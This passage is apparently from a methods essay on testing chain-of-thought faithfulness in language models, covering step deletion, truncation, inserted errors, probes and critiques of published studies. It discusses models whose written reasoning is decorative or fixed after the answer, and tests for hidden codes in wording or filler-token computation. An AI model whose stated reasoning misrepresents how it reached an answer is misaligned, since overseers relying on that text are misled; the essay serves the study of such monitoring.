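Deleting one step barely separates redundant steps from inert ones, since the effects are 0.05 and 0. With 100 runs in each condition, the standard error of the measured effect is about 0.04. An experimenter would need around 220 runs in each condition before an effect of 0.05 was twice its standard error. Presenting a step alone barely separates linked steps from inert ones, since the effects are 0.02 and 0, and reaching the same threshold would take around 2,000 runs. The sign of the interaction separates linked from redundant steps, but the interaction is zero for both cumulative and inert steps.

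No single column of the table identifies all four structures, but some pairs of columns do, such as deletion with isolation, or the interaction with the effect of deleting both steps.

The zero interaction for cumulative steps depends on using simple addition. Under Yanal's ordinary sum, two independent steps with these separate values would give 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.775. The actual 0.95 is higher, so Yanal's test would class the cumulative steps as linked. The interaction is also positive on the log-odds scale, where independent pieces of evidence add. The linked and redundant rows keep their signs under all three rules, so an experimenter can rely on large interactions but shouldn't read much into small ones. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) makes a similar distinction using information measures, which divide the contributions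 of a step and the text before it into unique, redundant and synergistic parts.

Serial steps can be mistaken for redundant ones. Suppose step 1 is "18 rows of 30 seats" and step 2 is "that makes 540 seats". Step 2 yields the answer alone, and so does step 1 if the model can multiply. The values of $v(S)$ would then resemble those in the redundant row, even though the model derived step 2 from step 1. $v(S)$ cannot reveal that derivation because it holds the wording of later steps fixed. A reader can see the derivation in the text, and an experimenter can test it by removing step 1 before the model writes step 2.

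### When every single-step test finds nothing

With two steps, deleting one and presenting the other alone are the same experiment, so single-step tests cover every combination. With more steps they don't. Suppose the model recalls four facts about the theatre:

1. It has 18 rows.
2. Each row has 30 seats.
3. The stalls hold 340 people.
4. The balcony holds 200 people.

Steps 1 and 2 together give 540, and so do steps 3 and 4. Let $v(S)$ be 0.95 whenever $S$ contains either pair, and 0.10 otherwise.

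| Experiment | Probability of 540 |
|---|---|
| Keep all four steps | 0.95 |
| Delete any one step | 0.95 |
| Present any one step alone | 0.10 |
| Keep no steps | 0.10 |
| Delete 1 and 2, or delete 3 and 4 | 0.95 |
| Delete 1 and 3, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, or 2 and 4 | 0.10 |

Deleting any one step has no effect, and neither does adding any one step to the bare question. Someone who ran only those tests would call all four steps inert, although the answer depends heavily on them. Vorobej noted this exception for arguments that contain two separate proofs. Deleting both steps of a linked pair also has no effect, because the other pair remains. Deleting one step from each pair does have an effect.

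The relation between two steps therefore depends on what else is in the chain. Steps 1 and 2 have an interaction of 0.85 when steps 3 and 4 are absent, and zero when they are present. Steps 1 and 3 have an interaction of −0.85 when steps 2 and 4 are present, so they look redundant there, even though a number of rows and a number of stalls seats are different pieces of information.

In general, deleting steps changes the answer only if it removes at least one step from every minimal sufficient set, meaning a set of steps that yields the answer but would not if any of them were dropped. This rule assumes that the model needs some of its steps and that adding a step never makes the answer less likely. If two minimal sufficient sets share no steps, changing the answer requires deleting at least two steps at once, and with five such sets it requires deleting at least five.

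*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports negative results from experiments that altered or removed one step and left the rest of the chain intact. The paper attributes these results to redundancy, since the model could still recover the correct answer from other steps even when the altered step was important. Its main experiments therefore keep a selection of steps and remove all the others. Reasoning models also repeat themselves. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found that 10.8% of the steps in their reasoning traces repeated another step or were repeated elsewhere.

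The number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test. A chain of $n$ steps has $2^n$ subsets, which is 1,024 for 10 steps and more than $10^{15}$ for 50. Testing only pairs still requires 1,225 deletions for 50 steps, or 122,500 answers at 100 runs each, and would miss any case with three separate routes to the answer. An experimenter needs some way to choose which steps to delete together.

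### Overdetermination

Philosophers and lawyers call the four-step problem overdetermination. In a standard example, two fires merge and destroy a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. If something is a cause only when the result would not have happened without it, then neither fire caused the loss.

In the 1980s, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a remedy called the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result and would not have been sufficient without it. Each fire passes this test, and so does step 1 of the theatre example, because steps 1 and 2 are sufficient together and step 2 is not sufficient alone. The test also gives a better definition of an inert step than a failed deletion does. A step is inert if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

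Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reached a similar verdict in 2005. Roughly, they count a factor as a cause if the result would depend on it after certain permitted changes to the other factors, called contingencies. If step 3 is missing, the answer depends on step 1, so step 1 is a cause. In a 2015 revision, Halpern required the other factors to keep their actual values. Step 1 is then only part of a cause, such as the presence of steps 1 and 3 together. In the theatre example, the revised definition gives four causes, which are exactly the four pairs whose deletion changes the answer. The NESS test therefore suits an experimenter who wants a verdict on each step, while Halpern's revision identifies the joint deletions to look for.

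Deletion also can't show whether the model uses both pairs of steps when all four are present. It might use only steps 1 and 2, and turn to steps 3 and 4 only when one of the first two is missing. Every value of $v(S)$ would be the same either way. Philosophers call this preemption and usually resolve it by looking at the events between cause and effect, which in a language model are its internal activations.

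### Do the old objections still apply?

Yu and Zenker objected that Walton's tests require judging an argument's strength before describing its structure. This objection mostly doesn't apply to an experiment, because an experimenter can record how often a model answers 540 without judging whether the steps are good reasons for that answer. The experimenter still has to decide how large a drop in that rate counts as an effect, but can use statistics to do so. *ICE*, for example, compares results with random baselines and applies significance tests.

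The problem of implicit premises is harder to avoid, because a model can supply a missing premise itself. In the argument from the wet swimming suit, the suit and the rule about wet suits would be linked steps for a model that didn't already know the rule. A model that knows the rule might reach the same conclusion 94% of the time from the wet suit alone, so deleting the rule would barely change how often it reaches that conclusion. The experiment would therefore find different structures for the two models, even though the text is the same.

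*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that other parts of a chain can restore what an intervention removes. In its extreme example, a strong model evaluating a logical expression might get the right answer after restarting from any step, so no step would matter by the standard of necessity.

This is a correct finding about causal dependence, because the stronger model's answer doesn't depend on the written rule. It becomes a mistake only if the experimenter presents it as a finding about the argument. To stop the model from filling the gap, the experimenter can use invented facts that no model could know, such as "everyone with a blue tag has been to Dorvale", but the results may not carry over to familiar subjects. Replacing the rule with its opposite also counteracts the model's background knowledge, but it introduces the problem with corruption, since the model now has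 a new claim to respond to.

### What causal dependence leaves out

Measuring $v(S)$ cannot show whether the reasoning is good, since an answer can depend on a bad step and not on a good one. It also cannot explain why steps interact. Two steps may have a joint effect because one states a rule and the other a case of it, or because together they happen to resemble a pattern from the model's training. Finally, $v(S)$ is specific to one model and one prompt, whereas a logical relation between two sentences is the same for every reader.

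These differences would matter less if the two kinds of dependence usually coincided. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) compared them in reasoning that QwQ-32B, an open model, produced on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. It compared relations between steps, labelled from the text, with a causal score from Bogdan and colleagues that measures how much a later step's probabilities change when the model cannot attend to an earlier one. The causal scores predicted the labelled relations better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to its nearest neighbours. Some of the mismatch may be measurement noise, because distance between steps seems to distort such scores. The comparison also concerned the effects of steps on other steps, and their effects on the answer could match the labelled relations more closely.

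Agreement among readers is not a reliable guide either. In the reading test by Levy and colleagues, even when at least half of the participants chose the same step, they were right only about 40% of the time.

### A protocol that uses both

So nobody should infer causal structure from the text alone. But the text is still useful for choosing experiments, because it suggests which of the many possible joint deletions are worth running. A usable protocol has four stages:

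1. A labeller, who may be a person or another model, reads the question and the chain and lists the minimal sets of steps that would justify the answer. The labeller does not see any results.
2. The experimenter derives predictions from the list. Keeping any one set should preserve the answer, and deleting one step from every set should change it.
3. The experimenter runs those tests, along with control deletions of the same number of steps that leave at least one set intact.
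4. The experimenter compares the results with the predictions and revises the proposed structure where they differ.

Suppose a chain has 50 steps and the labeller finds two separate sets of three. There are nine ways to delete one step from each set. Adding nine control pairs, two tests that each keep only one set, the full chain and the bare question gives 22 conditions, or 2,200 answers at 100 runs each. Testing every pair of steps in the chain would take 122,500 answers.

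If the answer stays the same after a deletion that was predicted to change it, the labeller may have missed another route to the answer, or the model may have supplied the missing step itself. The result for the bare question helps explain such cases, because if the model answers 540 without any steps, the whole chain is inert. If a control deletion changes the answer, the model depends on something the labeller thought irrelevant, such as a filler phrase. The controls cover only a sample of the remaining steps, so a passed test supports the proposed structure but doesn't rule out others.

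Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, come closest to this approach. For each step and for the answer, they label a minimal set of earlier steps from which it follows. They then measure how much the model's predictions still depend on the rest of the earlier reasoning, given that set, and count this extra dependence as unfaithful. Greater extra dependence was associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, but had no consistent relation to whether the answer was correct.

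Their method selects one minimal set for each step. In the theatre example, it would select either the rows and seats or the stalls and balcony, and treat the other pair as off the path to the answer. A labeller using the protocol above has to list both sets, because the prediction about joint deletions depends on both.

### How reliably can people and models label linked steps?

The protocol depends on good labels, and people find linkage hard to label consistently. In *Ranking the annotators*, Peldszus and Stede (2013) gave 26 students written guidelines and 23 short German texts of five segments each. One task was to mark whether a segment did its job only in combination with another, which is roughly what makes premises linked. On average, two students agreed on 73% of segments, compared with 50% expected by chance. That is a kappa of 0.46, meaning they achieved 46% of the possible agreement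 beyond chance. On one common scale, even tentative conclusions require 0.67. The students had about half an hour with the guidelines, and some were careless. The six who were best at finding the central claim reached 0.69 on the full labelling task, which included linkage. But the texts were artificial, and every segment played a clear part in the argument, which isn't true of most reasoning by language models.

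Some later projects did not separate linked from convergent support. Stab and Gurevych (2016) labelled 402 student essays for *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* but left linkage out, noting that it is often ambiguous in real texts. Their three labellers agreed fairly well on which statements supported which, with a kappa of 0.71. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2024) merged the two kinds of support in *CHECKWHY*, a collection of causal claims with supporting arguments, because the difference was hard to discern.

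Language models can plausibly label premises as linked or convergent. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI models to reconstruct 42 short arguments from a textbook, with one stage classifying premises this way. Two evaluators gave this classification an average of 2.85 out of 3. Their scores matched 80% of the time, the lowest rate for any of the five criteria they rated. They could see the textbook's own diagrams and accepted reasonable alternatives, so the scores measure whether a label is defensible more than whether another labeller would choose it. The structures also varied considerably when the system ran again on the same argument.

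In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) asked models to find the premises of each step in solutions to math problems. They defined a step's premises as a minimal set that suffices to check it. On four collections of problems, GPT-4o found 90% to 94% of the premises in the reference labels, and 69% to 86% of the premises it listed were correct. Another OpenAI model, o1-preview, produced the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 of these labels by hand and disagreed with four.

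The errors in that study were mostly extra premises. An unnecessary premise does little harm when the goal is only to check a step, but in the protocol it leads to a false prediction that a deletion will change the answer. Asking about one candidate premise at a time made this worse. On correct GSM8K solutions, the share of GPT-4o's listed premises that were right fell from 89% to 75%, partly because the model included premises of premises.

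Labelling pairs of steps also can't distinguish linked steps from convergent ones, because in both cases the diagram has one arrow from each step to the answer. The labeller must instead propose whole sets of steps, as Mukherjee and colleagues and Liu and colleagues require. Banfi and colleagues had a small open model label the relation between each pair of steps in a chain, and a check of 95 such relations found 85% agreement among model judges. None of these agreement figures measures whether the labels match what a model's answer depends on.

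Because labels vary so much, it makes sense to collect several for each chain and run the experiments for which they imply different results. If one labeller calls two steps linked and another calls them redundant, the first label implies that deleting one step will lower the probability of the answer by 0.83, and the second implies a drop of 0.05, using the invented figures from the two-step example. A few dozen runs would be enough to tell which label fits the model.

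## Cutting the reasoning short and inserting errors

The simplest way to choose which steps to remove is to cut the chain at some point and drop the rest. This needs no labels, and a chain of $n$ steps has only $n + 1$ places to cut, including before the first step and after the last. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used truncation alongside three other interventions, and many later experiments reuse its procedures.

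### Four interventions on one model

They mainly tested a model with 175 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained to be a helpful assistant. They gave it eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains were short by current standards, at four sentences on average. They then changed the chains in four ways:

1. **Early answering.** They cut the chain after each sentence in turn, starting with no sentences at all, and asked for the answer at once.
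2. **Adding mistakes.** Another model wrote a mistaken version of one sentence. They dropped everything after that sentence and let the original model continue its reasoning before it answered.
3. **Paraphrasing.** A model that could not see the question reworded the beginning of the chain, and the original model continued from there.
4. **Filler text.** They replaced the whole chain with dots, in strings of up to the length of the longest chain sampled for any question.

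Early answering is an elimination test that removes premises only from the end, so it measures $v(S)$ only when $S$ is the first $k$ steps. Adding mistakes resembles supposing that a premise is false, except that the model can also rewrite the later steps, so the result includes effects that pass through later text. Filler text suspends every premise at once but keeps the length, in case the model benefits merely from having more tokens to compute over. Paraphrasing checks whether the answer depends on a code hidden in the wording. It has no counterpart among the premise tests, because a reworded premise gives the same support.

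The area over the curve (AOC) summarizes the results of the first two tests. The curve shows how often the model gives the same answer as with the original chain, for each position of the cut or mistake. The area above it is roughly the average chance that the answer changes, so an AOC of 0 means the answer never changes.

| Task | AOC, early answering | AOC, adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
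|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The other three tasks had early-answering scores between those of HellaSwag and ARC Easy. The reasoning changed the answer on more than 60% of attempts at AQuA, but on fewer than 10% of attempts at the three lowest-scoring tasks. How much the answer depended on the reasoning had little to do with whether the reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA had the second-highest AOC even though reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag reasoning lowered accuracy.

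Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, which is evidence against a hidden code. Filler text did not improve accuracy, but this does not hold for newer models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, carry out intermediate steps of a problem while processing filler. A decoding method recovered the intermediate values from the models' internal activity with 82% to 94% accuracy.

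### Do larger models depend less on their reasoning?

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues measured only how often each model's answer changed between no reasoning and full reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. On addition problems, which let them control the difficulty, answers changed less often as the models got larger or the problems got easier. They concluded that anyone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

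Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three families of open models and found similar trends in some of them. But they noticed that weak models often favour one answer letter. A model that nearly always picks "A" will give the same answer with and without reasoning. They corrected for this by dividing the measure by how often a model picked the same letter after they shuffled the options. After this correction, the small models no longer looked unfaithful, and the measure closely followed accuracy ($R^2 = 0.74$).

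This makes sense, because a model that gets nearly every question right with or without the reasoning text must nearly always give the same answer in both cases. The measure shows that such a model doesn't need the text, but not that the text is unfaithful.

### Which step gets the credit

Truncation adds steps back in the order in which the model wrote them. The obvious score for step $k$ is the change it makes when it arrives:

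$$\Delta_k = v(\{1, \dots, k\}) - v(\{1, \dots, k-1\})$$

In the two-step theatre example, this score depends on which step came first. If the steps are linked, the number of rows is of little use without the number of seats per row, so step 1 scores 0.02 and step 2 scores 0.83. If they are redundant, the first guidebook is enough, so step 1 scores 0.80 and step 2 scores 0.05. The two steps contribute equally in both cases, but reversing their order would give nearly all the credit to the other step.

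One remedy is to average each step's score over all the orders in which the steps could arrive, which game theorists call the Shapley value. Every step then scores 0.425, whether the pair is linked or redundant. The credit is now fair, but the scores no longer separate the two structures. (The average also requires $v(2)$, which truncation never measures.)

A curve that is flat from the first sentence onwards is ambiguous for the same reason. The model's answer could have been fixed before it wrote anything, or the first sentence could have been enough to determine the answer, with the rest repeating it. Only the cut before the first sentence distinguishes these cases, and the AOC averages the result of that cut with the results of all the others.

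Truncation can also miss steps that provide a second way to reach the answer. In the theatre example with four facts, the probability of 540 stays at 0.10 after the number of rows, jumps to 0.95 after the seats per row, and stays there. The facts about the stalls and the balcony score zero, although they would have produced the answer without the first two.

### Following, ignoring or correcting an error

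Unlike a cut, an inserted error gives the model a new claim, which it may follow, ignore or correct. In one example, Jia and Mu replaced a step about mitochondria with the claim that the answer was clearly B, the Golgi apparatus. A model that ignores the claim keeps writing about mitochondria, while one that corrects it might point out that the Golgi apparatus packages proteins.

If the answer stays the same after an error is inserted, the model may have either ignored the error or corrected it. The difference matters because the model can correct an error only if the erroneous text influences it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two variants of this test that help distinguish these cases. One ends the reasoning immediately after the error, so the model has no room to write a correction. The other hides the question, so the model has only the corrupted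 reasoning. If it can then no longer answer correctly, it had probably been answering from the question and ignoring the reasoning.

A model can follow an inserted error and still give its original answer. In one question that Lanham and colleagues used, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model has to find the share of the whole population that own at least four, which is 7.2%. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model correctly calculated 6% from the false premise. None of the options was 6%, so it chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer. If the model had chosen 7.2%, the test would have recorded no effect, even though the model had followed the error.

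The effect of an inserted error also depends on how much room the model has to recover. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserts a bad thought at the start of the reasoning and lets the model continue, so that the drop in accuracy measures failure to recover. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a small change to a correct first step caused a substantial drop in accuracy, even though the model could continue and the next word it saw was "Alternatively".

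On every task in the table above, inserting a mistake changed the model's answer more often than cutting the reasoning short did. The model could have followed the mistakes, but chance could also explain the difference, because the model wrote the rest of its reasoning afresh after each mistake and would sometimes have reached a different answer without one.

### When the answer settles

Reasoning models write much longer chains, and researchers have used truncation to find out when their answers stop changing. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, changed its answer on only 32% of questions, and wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. After the researchers smoothed out brief flips, the answer stayed the same throughout in 99% of tool-selection cases,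 67% of multiple-choice questions and 23.5% of problems with numerical answers.

A forced answer can't show whether the text so far already reveals the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares three ways of predicting the final answer of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from part of a chain: a forced answer, a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity) and a second model that read only the text. On MMLU, the forced answer and the probe were accurate much earlier in the chain than the second model. When one question asked about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident from the start, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

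On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader improved at much more similar rates than on MMLU. The average gap between their rates was 0.417 for R1 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the gap narrowed less, from 0.435 to 0.227. On MMLU, the final answers of larger models in the R1 family were generally easier to predict early in the reasoning, which fits the earlier finding on model size.

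Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which the answer settles. To keep only chains that mattered, they dropped any question that the model answered correctly without reasoning. They call the sentence that produces the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, that rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the text for a Gemma 4 model and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. They found that its position depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task.

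They infer from the sudden jump that one sentence usually drives the model to its answer. But steps that work only in combination also produce a sudden jump when the last one is added, and the whole effect is then attributed to that last step.

They also tested the boundary by corrupting numbers on either side of it, in chains that gpt-oss-20b wrote for harder problems:

| Text the model saw | Same answer, 20% of numbers altered | Same answer, 50% altered |
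|---|---|---|
| Only the part up to the boundary, with errors | 61% | 27% |
| The whole chain, with errors only after the boundary | 95% | 72% |

They conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no influence on the answer. Removing that text never changed the answer in this test, but altering half of its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs, which doesn't fit this conclusion well. The model still reads the later text, and some of the errors there overrode earlier steps that were sufficient to produce the answer. Neither condition corrupted the earlier part while keeping the later text intact, so the test can't show whether the later text alone could have produced the answer.

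### A reasoning horizon

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, combined an error with a cut. They altered step $k$, removed all the steps after it and measured how much confidence the model lost. Their measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. The margin $m$ is the correct answer's logit minus that of its strongest rival, divided by a constant that makes models comparable. The normalised logit difference decay is then

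$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the NLDD is 75. A value above 100 means that the model now scores a wrong answer above the right one, and a negative value means that damaging the chain increased the right answer's margin.

The tests used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 100 problems from each of three tasks. On GSM8K, the average NLDD was about 96 for both DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3.1, and 61 for Gemma 2. On PrOntoQA, which asks for deductions about invented categories such as "wumpus", the average was 84 for DeepSeek-Coder, 21 for Llama and −52 for Gemma, even though Gemma got 99% of the answers right.

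The "reasoning horizon" is the step after the first at which the average NLDD peaks. They place it consistently at 70% to 85% of the chain and say that later steps contribute little or do harm. Their own figures are less consistent:

| Task | Llama | DeepSeek-Coder | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 8 steps | step 6 (75%) | step 5 (63%) | step 6 (75%) |
| Matching brackets, 12 steps | step 11 (92%) | step 11 (92%) | step 9 (75%) |
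| PrOntoQA, 16 steps | step 16 (100%) | step 16 (100%) | step 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine horizons fall within that range, and two of those are at the last step, so no later steps could be inert. A low value is also hard to interpret under this design. As they acknowledge, it could mean that the model relies little on step $k$ or that the earlier steps were already sufficient. In the theatre chain, altering the stalls figure and cutting the balcony would have no effect, because the rows and seats are still there. A high value is ambiguous too, since the loss could come from the error or from the missing steps. Cutting the chain at the same place but leaving step $k$ intact would separate these two effects.

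### Decisions before the first word

Truncation can't test anything earlier than the cut before the first sentence, but researchers can use a probe to examine the model's internal activity at that point. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did this for one kind of decision, whether to call an external tool such as a search function. They trained probes on the activity of two small reasoning models just before the first reasoning token. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test set. Their predictions matched those of probes at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

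They added this early signal to the model's internal values, or subtracted it, to test whether it affects the decision. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, while a signal from an unrelated task reversed none. In one case, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. The model originally explained that it couldn't play music. With the signal added, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

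This is good evidence of an early leaning that affects the outcome, but it doesn't show that the written reasoning has no effect. They kept applying the signal while the model wrote, so the signal could have changed the decision by changing the text. Tool choice is also the task where Datta and colleagues found the fewest changes of mind. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) summarises similar work on question answering by Cox and colleagues. They predicted final answers before the reasoning began, with scores above 0.9 on most tasks, and reversed more than half of those answers.

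### From a prefix to a step

Suppose a chain has 40 sentences, and the forced answer matches the final one from sentence 12 onwards but not before. The first 12 sentences are then sufficient for the model to give its final answer when forced to. A developer who only wants to stop the model early to save computation may not need to know more. But this doesn't show that the model had finished deliberating by sentence 12, because, as Scalena and colleagues point out, the request for an answer itself pushes the model to commit to one.

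If adding a step never makes the answer less likely, every sufficient set within the first 12 sentences must include sentence 12, because the first 11 were not sufficient. Sentence 12 therefore passes Wright's NESS test and is not inert. But the assumption can fail. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that cutting chains short turned some wrong answers into right ones, so later steps sometimes undo what earlier steps established.

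The cuts don't show what role any other sentence plays. Sentences 1 to 11 may contain premises that sentence 12 depends on, or they may be filler if sentence 12 is enough on its own. Sentences 13 to 40 may have no effect on the answer, or they may derive it a second time, in which case the model could reach the answer from the full chain even without sentence 12. To find out, an experimenter has to remove a sentence and keep the ones that follow it.

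## Deleting one sentence at a time

Deleting single sentences is an elimination test that needs no access to a model's internals, so it also works on commercial models. In *The illusion of reasoning*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) applied it to 16 models for one or two dollars per model per task. Their six tasks included SST-2 (deciding whether a film review is positive or negative), AG News (sorting news articles into four topics), GSM8K and MedQA (medical exam questions), though they did not test every model on every task.

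### Three tests and a score

They told each model to think step by step and split its response into sentences. For a response of $n$ sentences, they then sent the model $2n + 3$ new prompts, each of which repeated the question:

- $n$ prompts left out one sentence each. Necessity is the share of these in which the answer changed.
- $n$ prompts contained only one of the sentences. Sufficiency is the share in which the model still gave its original answer.
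- Three prompts contained all the sentences in random order, to see whether the order mattered.

They combine necessity and sufficiency into a score called step-level reasoning capacity:

$$\text{score} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

Here are the results for four models, with scores calculated from the averages:

| Model | SST-2 necessity | SST-2 sufficiency | Score | GSM8K necessity | GSM8K sufficiency | Score |
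|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 0.00 | 8.8% | 80.3% | 0.02 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 0.03 | 1.4% | 90.9% | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 0.00 | 3.6% | 93.4% | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 0.22 | 91.3% | 5.7% | 0.86 |

One of the film reviews was "very, very slow". GPT-5.4 wrote five sentences about it and still answered "negative" when any one of them was removed, or when any one was kept without the others. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote nine sentences and switched to "positive" when the experimenters removed the one about the emphasis in "very, very", even though the review was still in the prompt.

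DeepSeek-V3.2 is a general-purpose model, while DeepSeek trained R1-32B on the reasoning of its R1 model. The paper concludes from this contrast that the training objective determines faithfulness. But R1-32B began as a Qwen model, so it differs from V3.2 in more than its training objective. The task also limits what training can do. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that on the most serial tasks, where each operation needs the result of the one before, no training can produce a transformer that keeps its accuracy without the content of its chain of thought.

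### Which reasoning scores well

The theatre example shows what the score measures. Suppose for simplicity that the model either always or never answers 540 for a given set of steps.

| Steps in the chain | Necessity | Sufficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows, and seats per row (linked) | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| The same two steps and eight filler sentences | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
| The total from each of two guidebooks (redundant) | 0% | 100% | 0 |
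| Two separate linked pairs that each give the total | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Two steps that the model does not need (inert) | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Reasoning gets full marks only if it is a single linked argument, in which the answer depends on every sentence. Most people would call it careful to work out the total in two independent ways, but a model that did so would get zero, because deleting any one sentence would leave one of the calculations intact. This standard for genuine reasoning suits a long calculation better than a film review, where the reasons usually support the verdict independently.

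Redundant and inert steps get the same result in every column, partly because the sufficiency prompts repeat the question. A model that can answer from the question alone will do so whatever sentence comes with it. Only asking the question by itself distinguishes redundant steps from inert ones.

Filler also lowers the necessity score, which is an average over sentences. On SST-2, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 12.1 sentences on average and MiniMax wrote 8.2, so some of the difference between two models' scores may come from how much they write.

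### The argument against redundancy

Low necessity could mean redundancy, since a model with several routes to its answer would keep that answer whichever single sentence was deleted. Basu and Chakraborty try to rule this out by arguing that a model with $k$ independent routes has a necessity of at most $1/k$. GPT-5.4's necessity on SST-2 is 0.1%, or 1/1,000, so they infer that redundancy would require at least 1,000 routes. That would be absurd, because GPT-5.4's responses averaged about seven sentences.

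However, the inequality points the other way. With $N$ for necessity,

$$N \le \frac{1}{k} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k \le \frac{1}{N}$$

So a necessity of 0.1% allows at most 1,000 routes, which is consistent with there being only two. Two routes are enough to bring necessity to zero if each is fully sufficient, as with the two guidebooks. Concluding that there are at least 1,000 routes would require necessity to be *at least* $1/k$. This would hold if the model picked one of its routes at random and failed whenever the deletion had broken that route. But then the other routes would not be serving as backups, and redundancy here means having backups.

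They also argue from sufficiency. If any single sentence is enough to recover the answer, they argue, the model is not combining information, whereas they expect genuine reasoning to combine at least two observations. This again assumes that genuine reasoning is linked. They add that shuffling the sentences changed only 0.1% of GPT-5.4's answers on SST-2. This is inconsistent with sequential reasoning, as they say, but convergent reasons can come in any order.

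Asking for the answer without any reasoning gives better evidence. On SST-2, DeepSeek-V3.2 was one percentage point more accurate without reasoning, and Claude Opus was five points more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was only six points less accurate. These models could evidently judge most reviews directly, so their written steps probably had little effect on their answers in this task.

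### Genuine reasoning, scaffolding and decoration

The comparison with direct answers also lets them sort 22 combinations of model and task into three modes:

- **Genuine reasoning** (7 combinations): reasoning raises accuracy by more than 20 points, and necessity is above 20%.
- **Scaffolding** (6): reasoning raises accuracy by that much, but necessity is lower.
- **Decoration** (9): reasoning does not help that much, and necessity is low.

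No combination had high necessity without a large gain in accuracy. Basu and Chakraborty see this as validating the scheme, because they think steps can matter only if reasoning helps. But a model can follow steps that don't help it, as Lanham and colleagues' results on LogiQA showed. Basu and Chakraborty also found a case themselves. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to go through the key sentiment indicators one by one, its necessity on SST-2 rose to 20.6% and its accuracy fell from 95% to 76%. This result just barely counts as high necessity without a large gain in accuracy, which their reasoning rules out.

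Kimi-K2.5 on GSM8K is their main example of scaffolding. It solved 96% of the problems with reasoning and 2% without, yet deleting a sentence changed only 1.4% of its answers. They conclude that the structure of the reasoning helps but its specific content does not. But an ordinary worked solution would produce the same figures if its later lines repeated the results of earlier ones. To show that the content doesn't matter, an experimenter would have to replace all of it at once, as Fu and colleagues did with randomised reasoning.

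### Did the models answer at all?

Kimi's accuracy without reasoning is suspiciously low. It was 3% on SST-2, and 0% in a further test with three wordings of the request. The researchers tried the different wordings to rule out a formatting problem, and concluded that Kimi cannot answer correctly without reasoning. But SST-2 has only two possible answers, so random guessing would be right about half the time. An accuracy of 0% suggests that the scoring program could not read most of Kimi's responses as answers.

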